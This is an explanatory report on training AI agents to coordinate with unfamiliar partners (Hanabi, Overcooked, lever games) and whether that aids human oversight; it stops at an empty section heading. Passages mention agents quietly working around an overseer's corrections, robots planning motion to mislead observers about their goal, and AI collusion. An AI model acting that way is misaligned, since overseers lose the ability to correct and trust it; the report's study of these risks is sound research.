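# Training AI to coordinate with unfamiliar and weaker partners as an oversight tool

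## Why working with unfamiliar partners might make an AI easier to oversee

Some research in cooperative AI trains agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) to work well with partners they have never met, whether those are another company's systems, much weaker models or people. The methods come from games and robotics, and researchers first wanted them for teamwork. Some now hope the same training could also make agents easier to oversee. If unfamiliar partners can work with an agent, perhaps people can also follow what it is doing, predict what it will do and step in when it goes wrong.

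The methods address a fault in the usual way of training. Two agents that learn a task together can do very well at it through habits that no outsider understands. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Robots that train as a pair will settle on one side, left or right, and stop colliding. But when robots from two different pairs meet, they crash half the time.

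This fault did not show up in chess, Go or poker. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, and an agent that practises against copies of itself can become superhuman with a style that nobody else shares. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) observes that an "inhuman" strategy may even be an advantage there. Such a strategy is much less useful when the other player is on the same team.

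### The terms

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners it did not train with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of unfamiliarity: partners that differ only in random seed (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run), partners from a different implementation of the same algorithm, and partners from a different algorithm. Nearly all published cross-play scores for these methods come from partners that differ only in seed, and a person is much less familiar to an agent than those partners are.

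A convention, such as driving on the left, is an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners know it. When an agent scores much better in self-play than in cross-play, researchers usually take this as a sign that the agent relies on conventions from its own training run.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with an independently developed partner at the first meeting. Two friends who lose each other in New York City with no way to call face a similar problem, since each has to guess where the other will go, but they can rely on landmarks they both know. In the strict sense of zero-shot coordination, the two sides have agreed only on the training algorithm, and nothing in the problem has a label that both can read. Hu and colleagues picture several car makers whose self-driving vehicles will meet in traffic, and ask which learning rule the makers should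 agree on in advance. Treutlein and colleagues would let the makers share high-level ideas for the algorithm, but no code, parameters or random seeds.

Ad hoc teamwork drops zero-shot coordination's assumption that partners trained with an agreed algorithm. The agent has to cooperate with whatever partner turns up, however that partner learned to play, like someone who joins a football game in the park. This matters for oversight because people haven't been trained with any such algorithm. Papers on zero-shot coordination often name humans as the intended partners, but by the strict definition a human is an ad hoc teammate.

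In robotics, legibility is how well an observer can tell an agent's goal from its behaviour, and predictability is how well an observer can anticipate what it will do next. Dragan (2015) treats them as inferences in opposite directions, with legibility going from the motion to the goal and predictability from the goal to the expected motion. For example, when a person reaches for one of two glasses that stand close together, an observer who already knows which glass the person wants would expect a straight reach. A reach that swings wide to the outside looks odd, but it reveals the choice sooner. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed that the two properties can contradict each other.

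Research on language models uses "legibility" differently from robotics. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports "junior legibility", which is how closely a weaker model can anticipate a stronger model's text, piece by piece. A roboticist would call this predictability.

Finally, intervention means a human correcting, overriding or taking over from an agent while the task is running, rather than reviewing the work afterwards. For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can intervene during a lesson.

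### The two games behind most of the scores

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each person holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and a discard restores one. The game ends after three misplayed cards. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25.

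Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after the third mistake, while *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) counts such a game as zero.

Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning, which leads to private conventions. One self-play agent that Hu and colleagues examined would hint a particular colour to mean "discard your first card". Its partner from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged about 24 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.5 when paired with agents from other runs, although they differed only in random seed and some details of their neural networks.

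In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they deliver. Communication matters more in a harder successor. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), cooks trained through self-play signaled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with an unfamiliar partner they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish. Scores depend on the kitchen layout and can fall below zero in the newer version, so a score means little unless compared with others from the same kitchen.

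### From teamwork to oversight

Interest in these methods as an oversight tool has grown as other ways of monitoring advanced models have weakened. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that training results become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable, and that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some of what models write is already hard to follow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, while playing a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it had invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The model wrote these notes for itself, not for another agent, but a human supervisor would still have to learn the shorthand before using the notes to see what the model planned.

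The hope that partner training could help depends on four claims:

1. Training with strangers removes private conventions.
2. A human can follow the behaviour that remains.
3. A human who can follow the agent can predict what it will do next.
4. A human who can predict the agent can intervene in time.

All four are assumptions to test, though some start with more support than others.

Training with unfamiliar partners discourages a private code only if those partners misread it, since misreadings lose points. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours of the Hanabi cards between partners so that no single colour could carry a secret meaning. One of the resulting agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling cannot prevent because the code doesn't depend on which colour is named. Training could also remove the codes and leave agents with nothing to coordinate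 on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies this problem with two agents who must choose the same card without talking. It proposes letting each agent see where the other's attention lies, which gives them a signal that a newcomer can work out alone.

The argument is weakest where it moves from programs to people. The unfamiliar partners in training are almost always other programs, and a human may not be able to follow behaviour that a program can. Hu and colleagues call cross-play a cheap proxy for play with humans. Agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are indeed unlikely to manage with people, but passing that test does not show that an agent can work with people, because programs may share a background that people lack. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from the same kind of pretraining (the first, broad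 stage of a language model's training) may help independently written programs fit together. They add, fairly, that people who coordinate with strangers also draw on a shared sense of what actions mean. Hu and colleagues offer a little direct evidence that people can follow such agents. After playing with one of their own, they reported that it often used a colour hint to tell its partner to save a card. Experienced players don't typically do this, but Hu and colleagues thought it was easy to understand. That is the impression of the agent's designers, and a newcomer might have judged differently.

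The last two claims have precedents in research on human teams. Joint activity theory, as *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) summarises it, holds that teammates need common ground before they can anticipate one another. It also lists "directability", the capacity to assess what others are doing and change it as conditions change. Following, predicting and redirecting therefore go together in good teams, but it is possible to do one without another. For example, a casual chess player may see that a grandmaster is attacking the king and have no idea what the next move will be.

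*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes how automation surprises users who can't predict it, so they can only react, and in fast work they may have no time to recover. This makes a good case that prediction is necessary for intervening in time, but it isn't sufficient. A supervisor who sees a mistake coming also needs a working control, a few seconds to use it, and a safe state to put the system in.

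### An overseer is not quite a partner

An overseer resembles a weaker partner. Both know less than the agent, both have to rely on what it does or writes, and either may have to take over a half-finished job. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) discuss such people in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, including doctors who make the final decision on a treatment plan, judges who rule on cases presented by AI lawyers, and users who take back control of their computers. Their worked example is a proof that the first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n*+1)/2. A strong model might start with a generating function, which is correct but too advanced for many readers to follow. If it starts with the case *n* = 1 and proceeds by induction, an ordinary student could take over and finish the proof.

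Hanabi differs from oversight in that both players receive the same score, so neither ever has a reason to stop the other. An overseer is there because the agent might pursue the wrong goal, or the right goal by unacceptable means, and may need to disagree with it or shut it down. Training on a joint score gives the agent no practice at handling such disagreement, and no reward for making its own errors easy to spot or giving way when someone objects. It may even teach the agent to work around a weak teammate's mistakes, since that is one good way to succeed. This is helpful between partners, but an overseer has lost control of an agent that quietly works around corrections.

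Clearer behaviour can also do harm. West and colleagues warn that their method might make a model's reasoning more persuasive where that is undesirable, or help AI systems collude with each other.

In another respect, the overseer's job is easier than the partner's. A partner must be able to continue the task, whereas an overseer may only need to notice that something is wrong and stop it. This depends on checkability, meaning how reliably a weaker reader can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. A reader may be able to do that without being able to continue the work. Training an AI to be a good partner could therefore demand more than oversight requires in this respect, while leaving out disagreement altogether.

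### Where researchers disagree

West and colleagues are the most hopeful, and expect their method to produce systems that weaker agents can audit. They count a strong model's solution as intelligible to a weaker one if the weaker model can take over at random points without causing failure, and they train for that directly by having the two models take turns. The stronger model is the senior and the weaker one the junior, and handoff robustness is how much of the senior's solo performance remains when the junior takes over partway. Because the test is whether the junior can continue the work, nobody has to define intelligibility in advance, which is hard to do and would come out differently for different users. The method is closer to intervention than Hanabi is, since the senior cannot choose when to give up control, but the junior takes over because of a coin toss and never because it objects.

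A more sceptical view is that an AI can succeed with new partners without becoming easier for people to understand. The main evidence comes from Hanabi games in which people scored about as well with an agent trained to play with strangers as with a rule-based program, but strongly preferred the rule-based program and felt they understood it better. Jiao and colleagues, who build on West's method, concede part of this point. They write that success under handoffs does not establish that the junior model understands the senior model's reasoning, because the pair may succeed when they divide the work, when one corrects the other, or when the junior partly solves the problem itself.

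Chirra and colleagues doubt that coordination needs special training. They asked recent general-purpose language models to write game-playing programs for partners they would never see, and on OvercookedV2 these programs worked together better than the agents from the purpose-built methods they compared. If that holds up, improvements in general capability will provide much of the teamwork that specialised algorithms were meant to provide. But the partners were all programs. Some were human proxies, which learned from human games or follow rules that humans use, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with real people. The models had also been told to write for unseen partners, and when they were told to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs that relied more heavily on specialised conventions.

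## What the training objectives guarantee in theory

Whether training an AI to coordinate with unfamiliar partners removes private conventions depends on what the training rewards. Each method maximizes a quantity called its objective, and for several methods researchers have proved what kind of agent results. These proofs concern programs playing with other programs. A few games small enough to work out by hand show what the proofs guarantee and how little they imply about a person who is watching.

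### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce their method, Other-Play, with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are interchangeable, while the tenth stands out because it is slightly worse.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and the random seed decides which. They score 1 every time, so a test in self-play would reveal nothing wrong. But an agent from another training run will have chosen the same lever with probability only 1/9, so the expected score between strangers is about 0.11. Both agents could have identified the 0.9 lever from the payoffs alone, without any agreement. Self-play never teaches them to choose it, because it is the worst of the ten for a pair that trains together.

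Other-Play changes the partner. During training, the agent plays with a version of its partner whose labels a random symmetry of the game has scrambled. A symmetry here is any relabelling of situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards as they were. In the lever game, every reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the 0.9 lever. In symbols, the objective is

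*J*_OP(π) = average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where *J* is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies (their rules for choosing actions), and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now faces a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so it expects 1/9. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets 0.9 every time. Training therefore settles on the 0.9 lever, and because every independent run reasons from the same payoffs, strangers who both trained this way also score 0.9.

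In practice, the designer gives each agent its own scrambled view of every training game, for example by shuffling the colours in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues argue that if players share no labels, Other-Play is the best learning rule for all of them to adopt, and that a designer whose partner uses it cannot do better by using a different rule.

This result holds only if the designer supplies the symmetries, which is easy for card colours and much harder for a city street, and if the partner also trained with Other-Play. People coordinate using cues that the theory rules out, such as which lever is leftmost or nearest the door. Someone might also choose the 0.9 lever because it is the odd one out, but the theorem is no reason to expect that.

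### Two best answers that clash

The argument for Other-Play also assumes that its objective has only one best solution, but Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game with two. Two players each pull one of two levers, for two rounds. In each round they gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so Other-Play agents pull at random. Half the time they match, and they can then both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan guarantees a win in the second round after a match and earns half a point per game on average, so both have the same value under the objective. But when an agent that repeats meets an agent that switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and they lose half a point on average. Independent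 training runs did produce agents of both kinds.

Repeating what just worked probably seems obvious to a person. Treutlein and colleagues note that a shared preference for simplicity would lead agents to do this. Other-Play does not include such a preference, so an agent can be optimal by its standard and still do something a newcomer wouldn't expect.

Treutlein and colleagues repair the method with a tie-breaking rule, which ranks the optimal policies so that everyone picks the same one, and they prove that the repaired version solves the formal problem. Their implementation ranks policies using a neural network with random weights that all the designers share. Any ranking works as long as everyone uses it. The ranking is therefore another convention, agreed between the designers instead of between the agents, which is why they concluded that the field had formalised the wrong problem.

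In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an unrelated extra job in a later round. After a mismatch, optimal agents use that difference to decide which of them should change levers. Scrambling labels cannot remove this convention because the extra job is a real feature of the game, yet a human partner would be unlikely to guess it. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer agents that pull at random again after a mismatch, but such agents score lower on the objective.

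### Off-Belief Learning

Codes such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" also survive Other-Play. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets the inferences that make such codes possible. When a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the card is green, whatever the player was thinking. But the inference that the player wants it played now is sound only if both players follow the same habits.

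Off-Belief Learning separates what an agent believes about the past from what it expects of the future:

1. The designer picks a reference policy, usually one that acts completely at random.
2. At each turn, the agent estimates what it cannot see (its own cards, for example) as if the reference policy had made every past move.
3. It chooses the action with the best expected score, assuming that from now on all players will follow the new policy that it is learning, and that they too will treat past moves as the reference policy's.
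4. The result is the level-one policy. To train level two, the designer repeats the procedure with level one as the reference, and so on upwards.

A level-one agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a random player had made them. A random player might have given any hint, so the agent learns only the facts a hint reveals and infers nothing from the partner's choice to give it. Level one is therefore "grounded", meaning it plays from game facts alone. A level-two agent interprets its partner's past moves as those of a sensible level-one player. If the partner passes up a move that looked good, the level-two agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Each level interprets past moves as coming from the level below, but expects future play at its own level.

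Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents trained in self-play use the light. They score 10 with their own partner but −10 with agents from about half of the other runs, which have learned the opposite code. Level-one agents remove the barrier. Their Bob treats the light as random, so using it wouldn't help Alice, but he can guess correctly once he sees the pet, whatever he assumes about her. They score 5 with their own partner and with level-one agents from other runs.

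The separation of past and future matters. Training Alice with a Bob who really acts at random would also make signals meaningless, but Bob would then guess at random even when he could see the pet, so Alice would learn to end the game and take her 1 point.

Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning produces exactly one level-one policy from a given reference policy, once the designer has fixed how strongly the agent favours better actions. So in principle, separate training runs produce the same agent. The proof requires players to take turns. In a one-step game with simultaneous choices, such as the lever game, Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play. A designer can avoid this by having the players choose in order and hiding the first choice from the second player.

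In the lever game, the repair leads all the agents to learn the same policy, which is to choose at random among the nine 1-point levers. The player who goes second assumes that the other pulled a lever at random, so each 1-point lever is worth 0.1 and the odd lever 0.09. That player therefore picks one of the nine at random. The player who goes first expects this and does the same, so their expected score is 0.11, as in self-play. Further levels change nothing, because the choices stay spread over the nine. A unique solution therefore guarantees that agents learn the same policy, but not that they score well.

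Off-Belief Learning may suit human readers better than Other-Play. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason only a few steps about what others are thinking, and fewer when they expect inexperienced partners. A level-one agent requires almost no such reasoning. Its hints mean what they literally reveal, and an observer can often check its reasons against the visible state of the game, because the level-one Hanabi agent already knew both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards it played. At higher levels the meanings become less literal, but an analyst can derive them from the level below, so a person could potentially learn them.

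A level-one agent still has limits as a partner for people, because it ignores everything they imply. If someone points out a card's colour to mean "play this now", the agent learns the colour but misses the request. Hu and colleagues also concede that people try to discard cards as predictably as possible in Hanabi and that their method doesn't capture this, so an agent that is free of codes can still lack a habit that human players use to help each other.

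### More randomness in training

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and Off-Belief Learning needs a reference policy. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither. A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a team game in which players see different things. Entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its choices, and most training already adds a small bonus for it to keep agents exploring. The paper proves that once this bonus passes a certain finite size, training leads from any starting point to the same joint policy, which respects every symmetry of the game.

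A game with three buttons shows why. If both players press button 1, or both press button 2, they get 2 points. If one presses 1 and the other presses 2, they lose 2 points. If either presses button 3, they get 1 point whatever the other does. Self-play agents settle on button 1 or button 2, so agents trained separately average zero when paired. A large entropy bonus makes every partner erratic, so button 3 becomes the best choice. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action. The agents keep the actions that work best when everyone is a bit unreliable, which seems like good preparation for playing with people.

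The theorem is narrower than the paper's first version claimed. In an erratum, Forkel and colleagues say the proof holds for training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Their extension to the noisy, finite steps of real training contained a mistake that they haven't been able to repair, though they still believe the extension is true. The proof also covers only policies that store a separate entry for every possible history. Hanabi has too many histories for this, so agents use neural networks instead.

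Even where the theorem applies, the common policy can be a poor one. In a variant of the pet game, Forkel and colleagues deducted 3 points for removing the barrier, and agents trained with high entropy learned to remove it. With a deduction of 8, removing it would still bring 2 points, against 1 for ending the game. But Bob acts so randomly during training that he might guess wrong even when he can see the pet, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, scores with unfamiliar partners matched self-play scores only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested the method again in October 2026. In its card-choosing game, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores remained at every setting. In OvercookedV2, the gap closed only after self-play performance had dropped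 substantially. A small gap may therefore mean only that the agents do equally badly with every partner.

### Fictitious Co-Play

All of these methods try to make the two sides arrive at the same way of playing. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead prepare one agent for partners who may play in many different ways. Their method is called Fictitious Co-Play. They first train 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed, and save three copies of each: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end. Then they freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

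The partners in the pool differ in their conventions because they come from different seeds, and in skill because some are early copies. They are frozen, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. This is ad hoc teamwork, and of the methods so far it is the closest to working with a beginner.

However, it comes with no theorem about strangers. The objective is an average score over the pool, so performance with new people depends on whether the pool resembles them. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, an agent trained as the best response to self-play agents would choose at random among the 1-point levers, since none of its partners ever pulls the other one. Adding untrained partners who pull at random doesn't help, because a 1-point lever is still worth slightly more with them. Two such agents would again score 0.11 on average.

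*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a more worrying case in *Overcooked*. Cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every skilled agent in the training pool has learned to make onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts on a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan. The pool contains partners that are bad at the task, but none with a goal other than the highest score. An overseer will sometimes have a different goal, for instance when they don't approve of the fastest way to finish a job.

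### Legibility and predictability as formulas

Research on robot motion starts from the observer instead of the score. Dragan and colleagues defined predictability mathematically in 2013, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives more detail. They assume that an observer expects a robot to act efficiently, and they measure efficiency by a cost *C*, such as the length of the path. When the goal is known, a motion's predictability score is exp(−*C*), so lower-cost motions are more predictable. The observer still considers higher-cost motions possible, but exponentially less likely.

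Legibility reverses the direction. The observer has seen part of a motion and works out the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | motion so far) is proportional to *P*(motion so far | goal) × *P*(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought each goal was before the robot moved. A motion is legible if the probability of the true goal rises quickly. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score, which averages that probability over the motion, with more weight on the early part.

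Suppose a robot is heading for goal A, and an observer thinks goals A and B are equally likely. The robot can move directly or take a detour that bends away from B. For a single step, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability as the likelihood of the motion given the true goal, and legibility as the probability of the true goal given the motion.

| Move | Likelihood if the goal is A | Likelihood if the goal is B | Observer's belief in A afterwards |
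|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55 |
| Detour | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86 |

The direct move is twice as predictable as the detour but barely reduces the observer's uncertainty, whereas the detour removes most of it. Legibility depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores a robot's actions by the logarithm of that ratio, comparing the intended goal with the alternative that an observer could most easily confuse it with. On this scale the direct move scores 0.18 and the detour 1.79.

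Legibility also depends on the observer's starting beliefs, so the same action can be legible to one person and not to another. If the observer had given A only a 20% chance, the direct move would raise that to 23% and the detour to 60%. Dragan and Srinivasa note that it is also difficult to find out which cost function each observer expects the robot to minimise. If the robot gets this wrong, its actions will not be clear to the real observer.

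### A perfect partner that nobody can read

None of the coordination objectives contains a term like the last column of that table. Self-play maximises the team's score *J*. Other-Play maximises the same score with relabelled partners, and Fictitious Co-Play maximises its average over a pool. The entropy bonus rewards spread in the agent's own choices, which makes the agent less predictable during training if it does anything for an observer at all. Off-Belief Learning comes closest, since it includes players who form beliefs, but those beliefs are about hidden cards and pets rather than about what the agent intends. The test has the same gap as the training. As Wolski and colleagues define it, the cross-play score of two pairs, π and ρ, is

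½ × [*J*(π₁, ρ₂) + *J*(ρ₁, π₂)]

This objective averages two team scores, one for each way of swapping partners. It does not require any player to guess what another is doing.

An agent can therefore be built that passes every such test but whose actions no observer can follow. For example, suppose a warehouse has ten parcels on a shelf and two workers, one of them the agent, who move in separate aisles and cannot get in each other's way. The team earns 1 point for each parcel delivered before closing time, and the agent is fast enough to deliver all ten by itself. It takes the parcels in the order set by a private random list, and each time it walks to the middle of the shelf before turning towards the next parcel.

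This agent's team scores 10 whether the partner is a copy of it, an agent from another company, a beginner or someone who never moves, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is zero. Ten is the highest possible score, so the agent is also an optimal solution for Other-Play and an optimal partner for any pool. Yet an observer who guesses which parcel the agent will touch first will be right one time in ten, and watching it walk to the middle of the shelf doesn't improve the odds. If one parcel is fragile and the observer wants to stop the agent from touching it, the observer gets no warning until the agent turns, which may be too late.

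An agent that works from left to right and announces every parcel could score just as well, but training on the score doesn't favor it. Methods with a unique solution, such as Off-Belief Learning, don't help either. Off-Belief Learning chooses evenly among equally good actions, so independent runs would agree on a policy that picks parcels at random.

Real agents are not as extreme as this, but they can do a great deal without being understood. In tests by Strouse and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play agents and untrained partners together delivered an average of 8.6 dishes per game, against 11.2 with skilled partners. An untrained partner presses buttons at random, so it cannot have followed anything the agent did. A high cross-play score is already weak evidence that an agent can work with people. It is even weaker evidence of legibility, since the warehouse agent coordinates with every possible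 stranger without being understood.

### Games that cannot be won alone

There is a good reply to the warehouse example, which is that it leaves out everything that makes coordination hard. In many games one player knows something that the other needs, and then the score does depend on how well the partner reads the agent. The pet game makes the connection exact. If Bob guesses, and is right with probability *p*, the team expects

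10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

points, less whatever Alice paid to inform him. Every ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 2 points. Here the objective does contain an observer's accuracy, because the observer is on the team. A light code that a stranger cannot read leaves *p* at one half and earns nothing. Removing the barrier raises *p* to 1, and it is worth paying 5 points for. Alice gives up some efficiency to be understood, much as the robot does when it takes the detour.

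Hanabi is similar because players depend on each other's hints. When the partner is also a stranger, a message earns points only if someone who never learned the sender's habits can understand it. This is the best theoretical case for expecting legible behaviour from training with strangers, and it implies that the choice of game matters at least as much as the choice of method. In the original *Overcooked*, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have no hidden facts to communicate, although knowing where the other is going can still help.

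However, the reply covers less than oversight needs. Bob learns which pet it is, but he already knew what Alice was trying to achieve. Legibility, as Dragan and colleagues define it, concerns an observer who is unsure of the goal, as an overseer may be. The score also rewards clarity only to the partners in training, and only about matters that affect points. If those partners are programs trained in the same way, a code they can all work out earns as many points as plain signals.

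A designer could close the gap by including an observer in the objective, as roboticists do, and rewarding the agent when the observer guesses its goal correctly. This requires a model of the particular people who will be watching. It also makes deception possible, since a robot that can calculate which motion will reveal its goal can also calculate which one will make an observer confident of the wrong goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same formalism to this kind of deception.

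## Tests in which AI agents play with other AI agents

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from tests in which every player is a program, because programs can play thousands of games at little cost.

### Cross-play matrices

A cross-play matrix is a table of scores for every pairing of agents. A researcher trains agents with the same method in several separate runs, then pairs the first player from each run with the second player from each run. The cells on the diagonal hold the scores of players that trained together, and their average is the self-play score. The other cells hold the scores of players from different runs, and their average is the cross-play score.

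For example, suppose four self-play runs learn the pet game, in which Alice can use a light to tell Bob whether a pet is a cat or a dog. In runs A and B the light means "cat", and in runs C and D it means "dog".

| | Bob from A | Bob from B | Bob from C | Bob from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from A | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice from B | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alice from C | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
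| Alice from D | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10 and the average cross-play score is about −3.3. No pair actually scores −3.3, because each pair either reads the signal correctly every time or gets it wrong every time. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in the card game Yokai also fall into clusters. They also point out that one bad training run lowers a whole row and column of the cross-play table, so the 56 cross-play cells from eight runs are not independent results.

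Agents are less likely to agree by luck when there are more possible conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents on a small grid must reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to divide the destinations among them. Agents trained in ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own partners but 77 with partners trained from other random seeds. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied pool of partners, raised the score with partners from other seeds to only 236. The paper's method penalises training partners for entering certain states, which pushes them into different ways of doing the task. Agents trained with this method scored 957 with partners from other seeds.

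### Seeds, implementations and algorithms

An unfamiliar partner can be an agent trained with a different random seed, a different implementation of the same algorithm, or a different algorithm. Researchers nearly always test only different seeds, because properly testing different implementations would require several teams to code the same method independently from its description.

Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut is safe for Other-Play, the method that scrambles a game's interchangeable labels during training. They created 22 implementations by varying details that engineers might choose differently, such as the type of neural network, the starting weights and how much future rewards count, and trained each with eight seeds in Yokai. They dropped 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 in self-play, since pairing incompetent agents reveals little about coordination.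 Among the 11 they kept, partners from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 points, and partners from different implementations averaged 4.85. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure (4.75 to 4.94) lies inside the interval for the first (4.61 to 5.17).

So a researcher who tests Other-Play in Yokai only across seeds probably isn't missing much by leaving out other implementations. Other-Play agents still do worse with strangers than with the partners they trained with. In published results for the nine-card version, they scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 with agents from other seeds, so most of the loss occurs even when the implementation stays the same.

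The 22 versions in the test were also less independent than agents from separate companies would be. One team made them all by adjusting the same underlying learning algorithm, and none of the details the team lists concerns Other-Play itself, such as which symmetries to scramble. Two companies could easily choose different symmetries. Wolski and colleagues say it remains open whether the finding holds for other games, other learning algorithms or other methods such as Off-Belief Learning. They also left out partners trained with different algorithms, which fall outside zero-shot coordination in the strict sense.

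### Harder games for strangers

Agents can score lower in cross-play than in self-play because they meet situations they never practised, rather than because they rely on private conventions. *OvercookedV2* showed that this caused most of the gap in the original Overcooked. It trained ten agents, had them play each other, and saved situations that came up. Each agent then practised with copies of itself, starting from those situations. No two agents trained together, so they could not have agreed on any signals. Their cross-play score still rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen, and from 138 to 193 in another, close to the self-play score of 200. Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

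The researchers saw the same weakness when they played with older Overcooked agents themselves. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. It had learned every step of the recipe but had not encountered a kitchen in that state in training. Good cross-play in the original game is therefore mostly evidence of broad practice, which doesn't require either agent to understand the other.

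*OvercookedV2* makes understanding matter. Cooks can see only part of the kitchen, the required recipe changes at random, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The benchmark has three kinds of kitchen:

- In the "grounded" kitchens, the informed cook can pay 5 points to press a button that displays the recipe. This is the pet game's removable barrier in another form.
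- In the "test-time" kitchens there is no such button, but both cooks find out when a delivery succeeds. They have to work out a signal during the game.
- In the "demo" kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to cook it.

Earlier methods did badly in all of these kitchens. In the simpler test-time kitchen, Other-Play agents averaged 121 in self-play and −3 with agents from other seeds. Other-Play requires a separate list of symmetries for each kitchen, and an agent with a fixed way of signalling cannot adjust when a partner misreads its signals. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored poorly even in self-play, and the researchers thought this might be partly because the pool of training partners was small. They left Off-Belief Learning out of their comparison, but expected it to learn to use the button and struggle in the test-time kitchens.

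In Yokai, players take turns to look privately at two face-down cards, move a card, and reveal or place a hint. They try to gather the cards of each colour into connected groups, and end the game when they think they have succeeded. A move can carry information, because a player who puts two cards side by side may be implying that they match.

Chirra and colleagues reproduce the game designers' scores for the version with nine cards and perfect memory. Ordinary self-play agents scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents trained from other seeds. A large entropy bonus, which makes agents act more randomly in training, raised the cross-play score to 4.1, and Other-Play raised it to 4.8. Off-Belief Learning reached only 2.8 at level four. In harder versions, with imperfect memory or 16 cards, some of these methods scored zero even in self-play.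 Those agents had not learned the game, so their scores are not evidence about conventions.

### Bots that learned from human games

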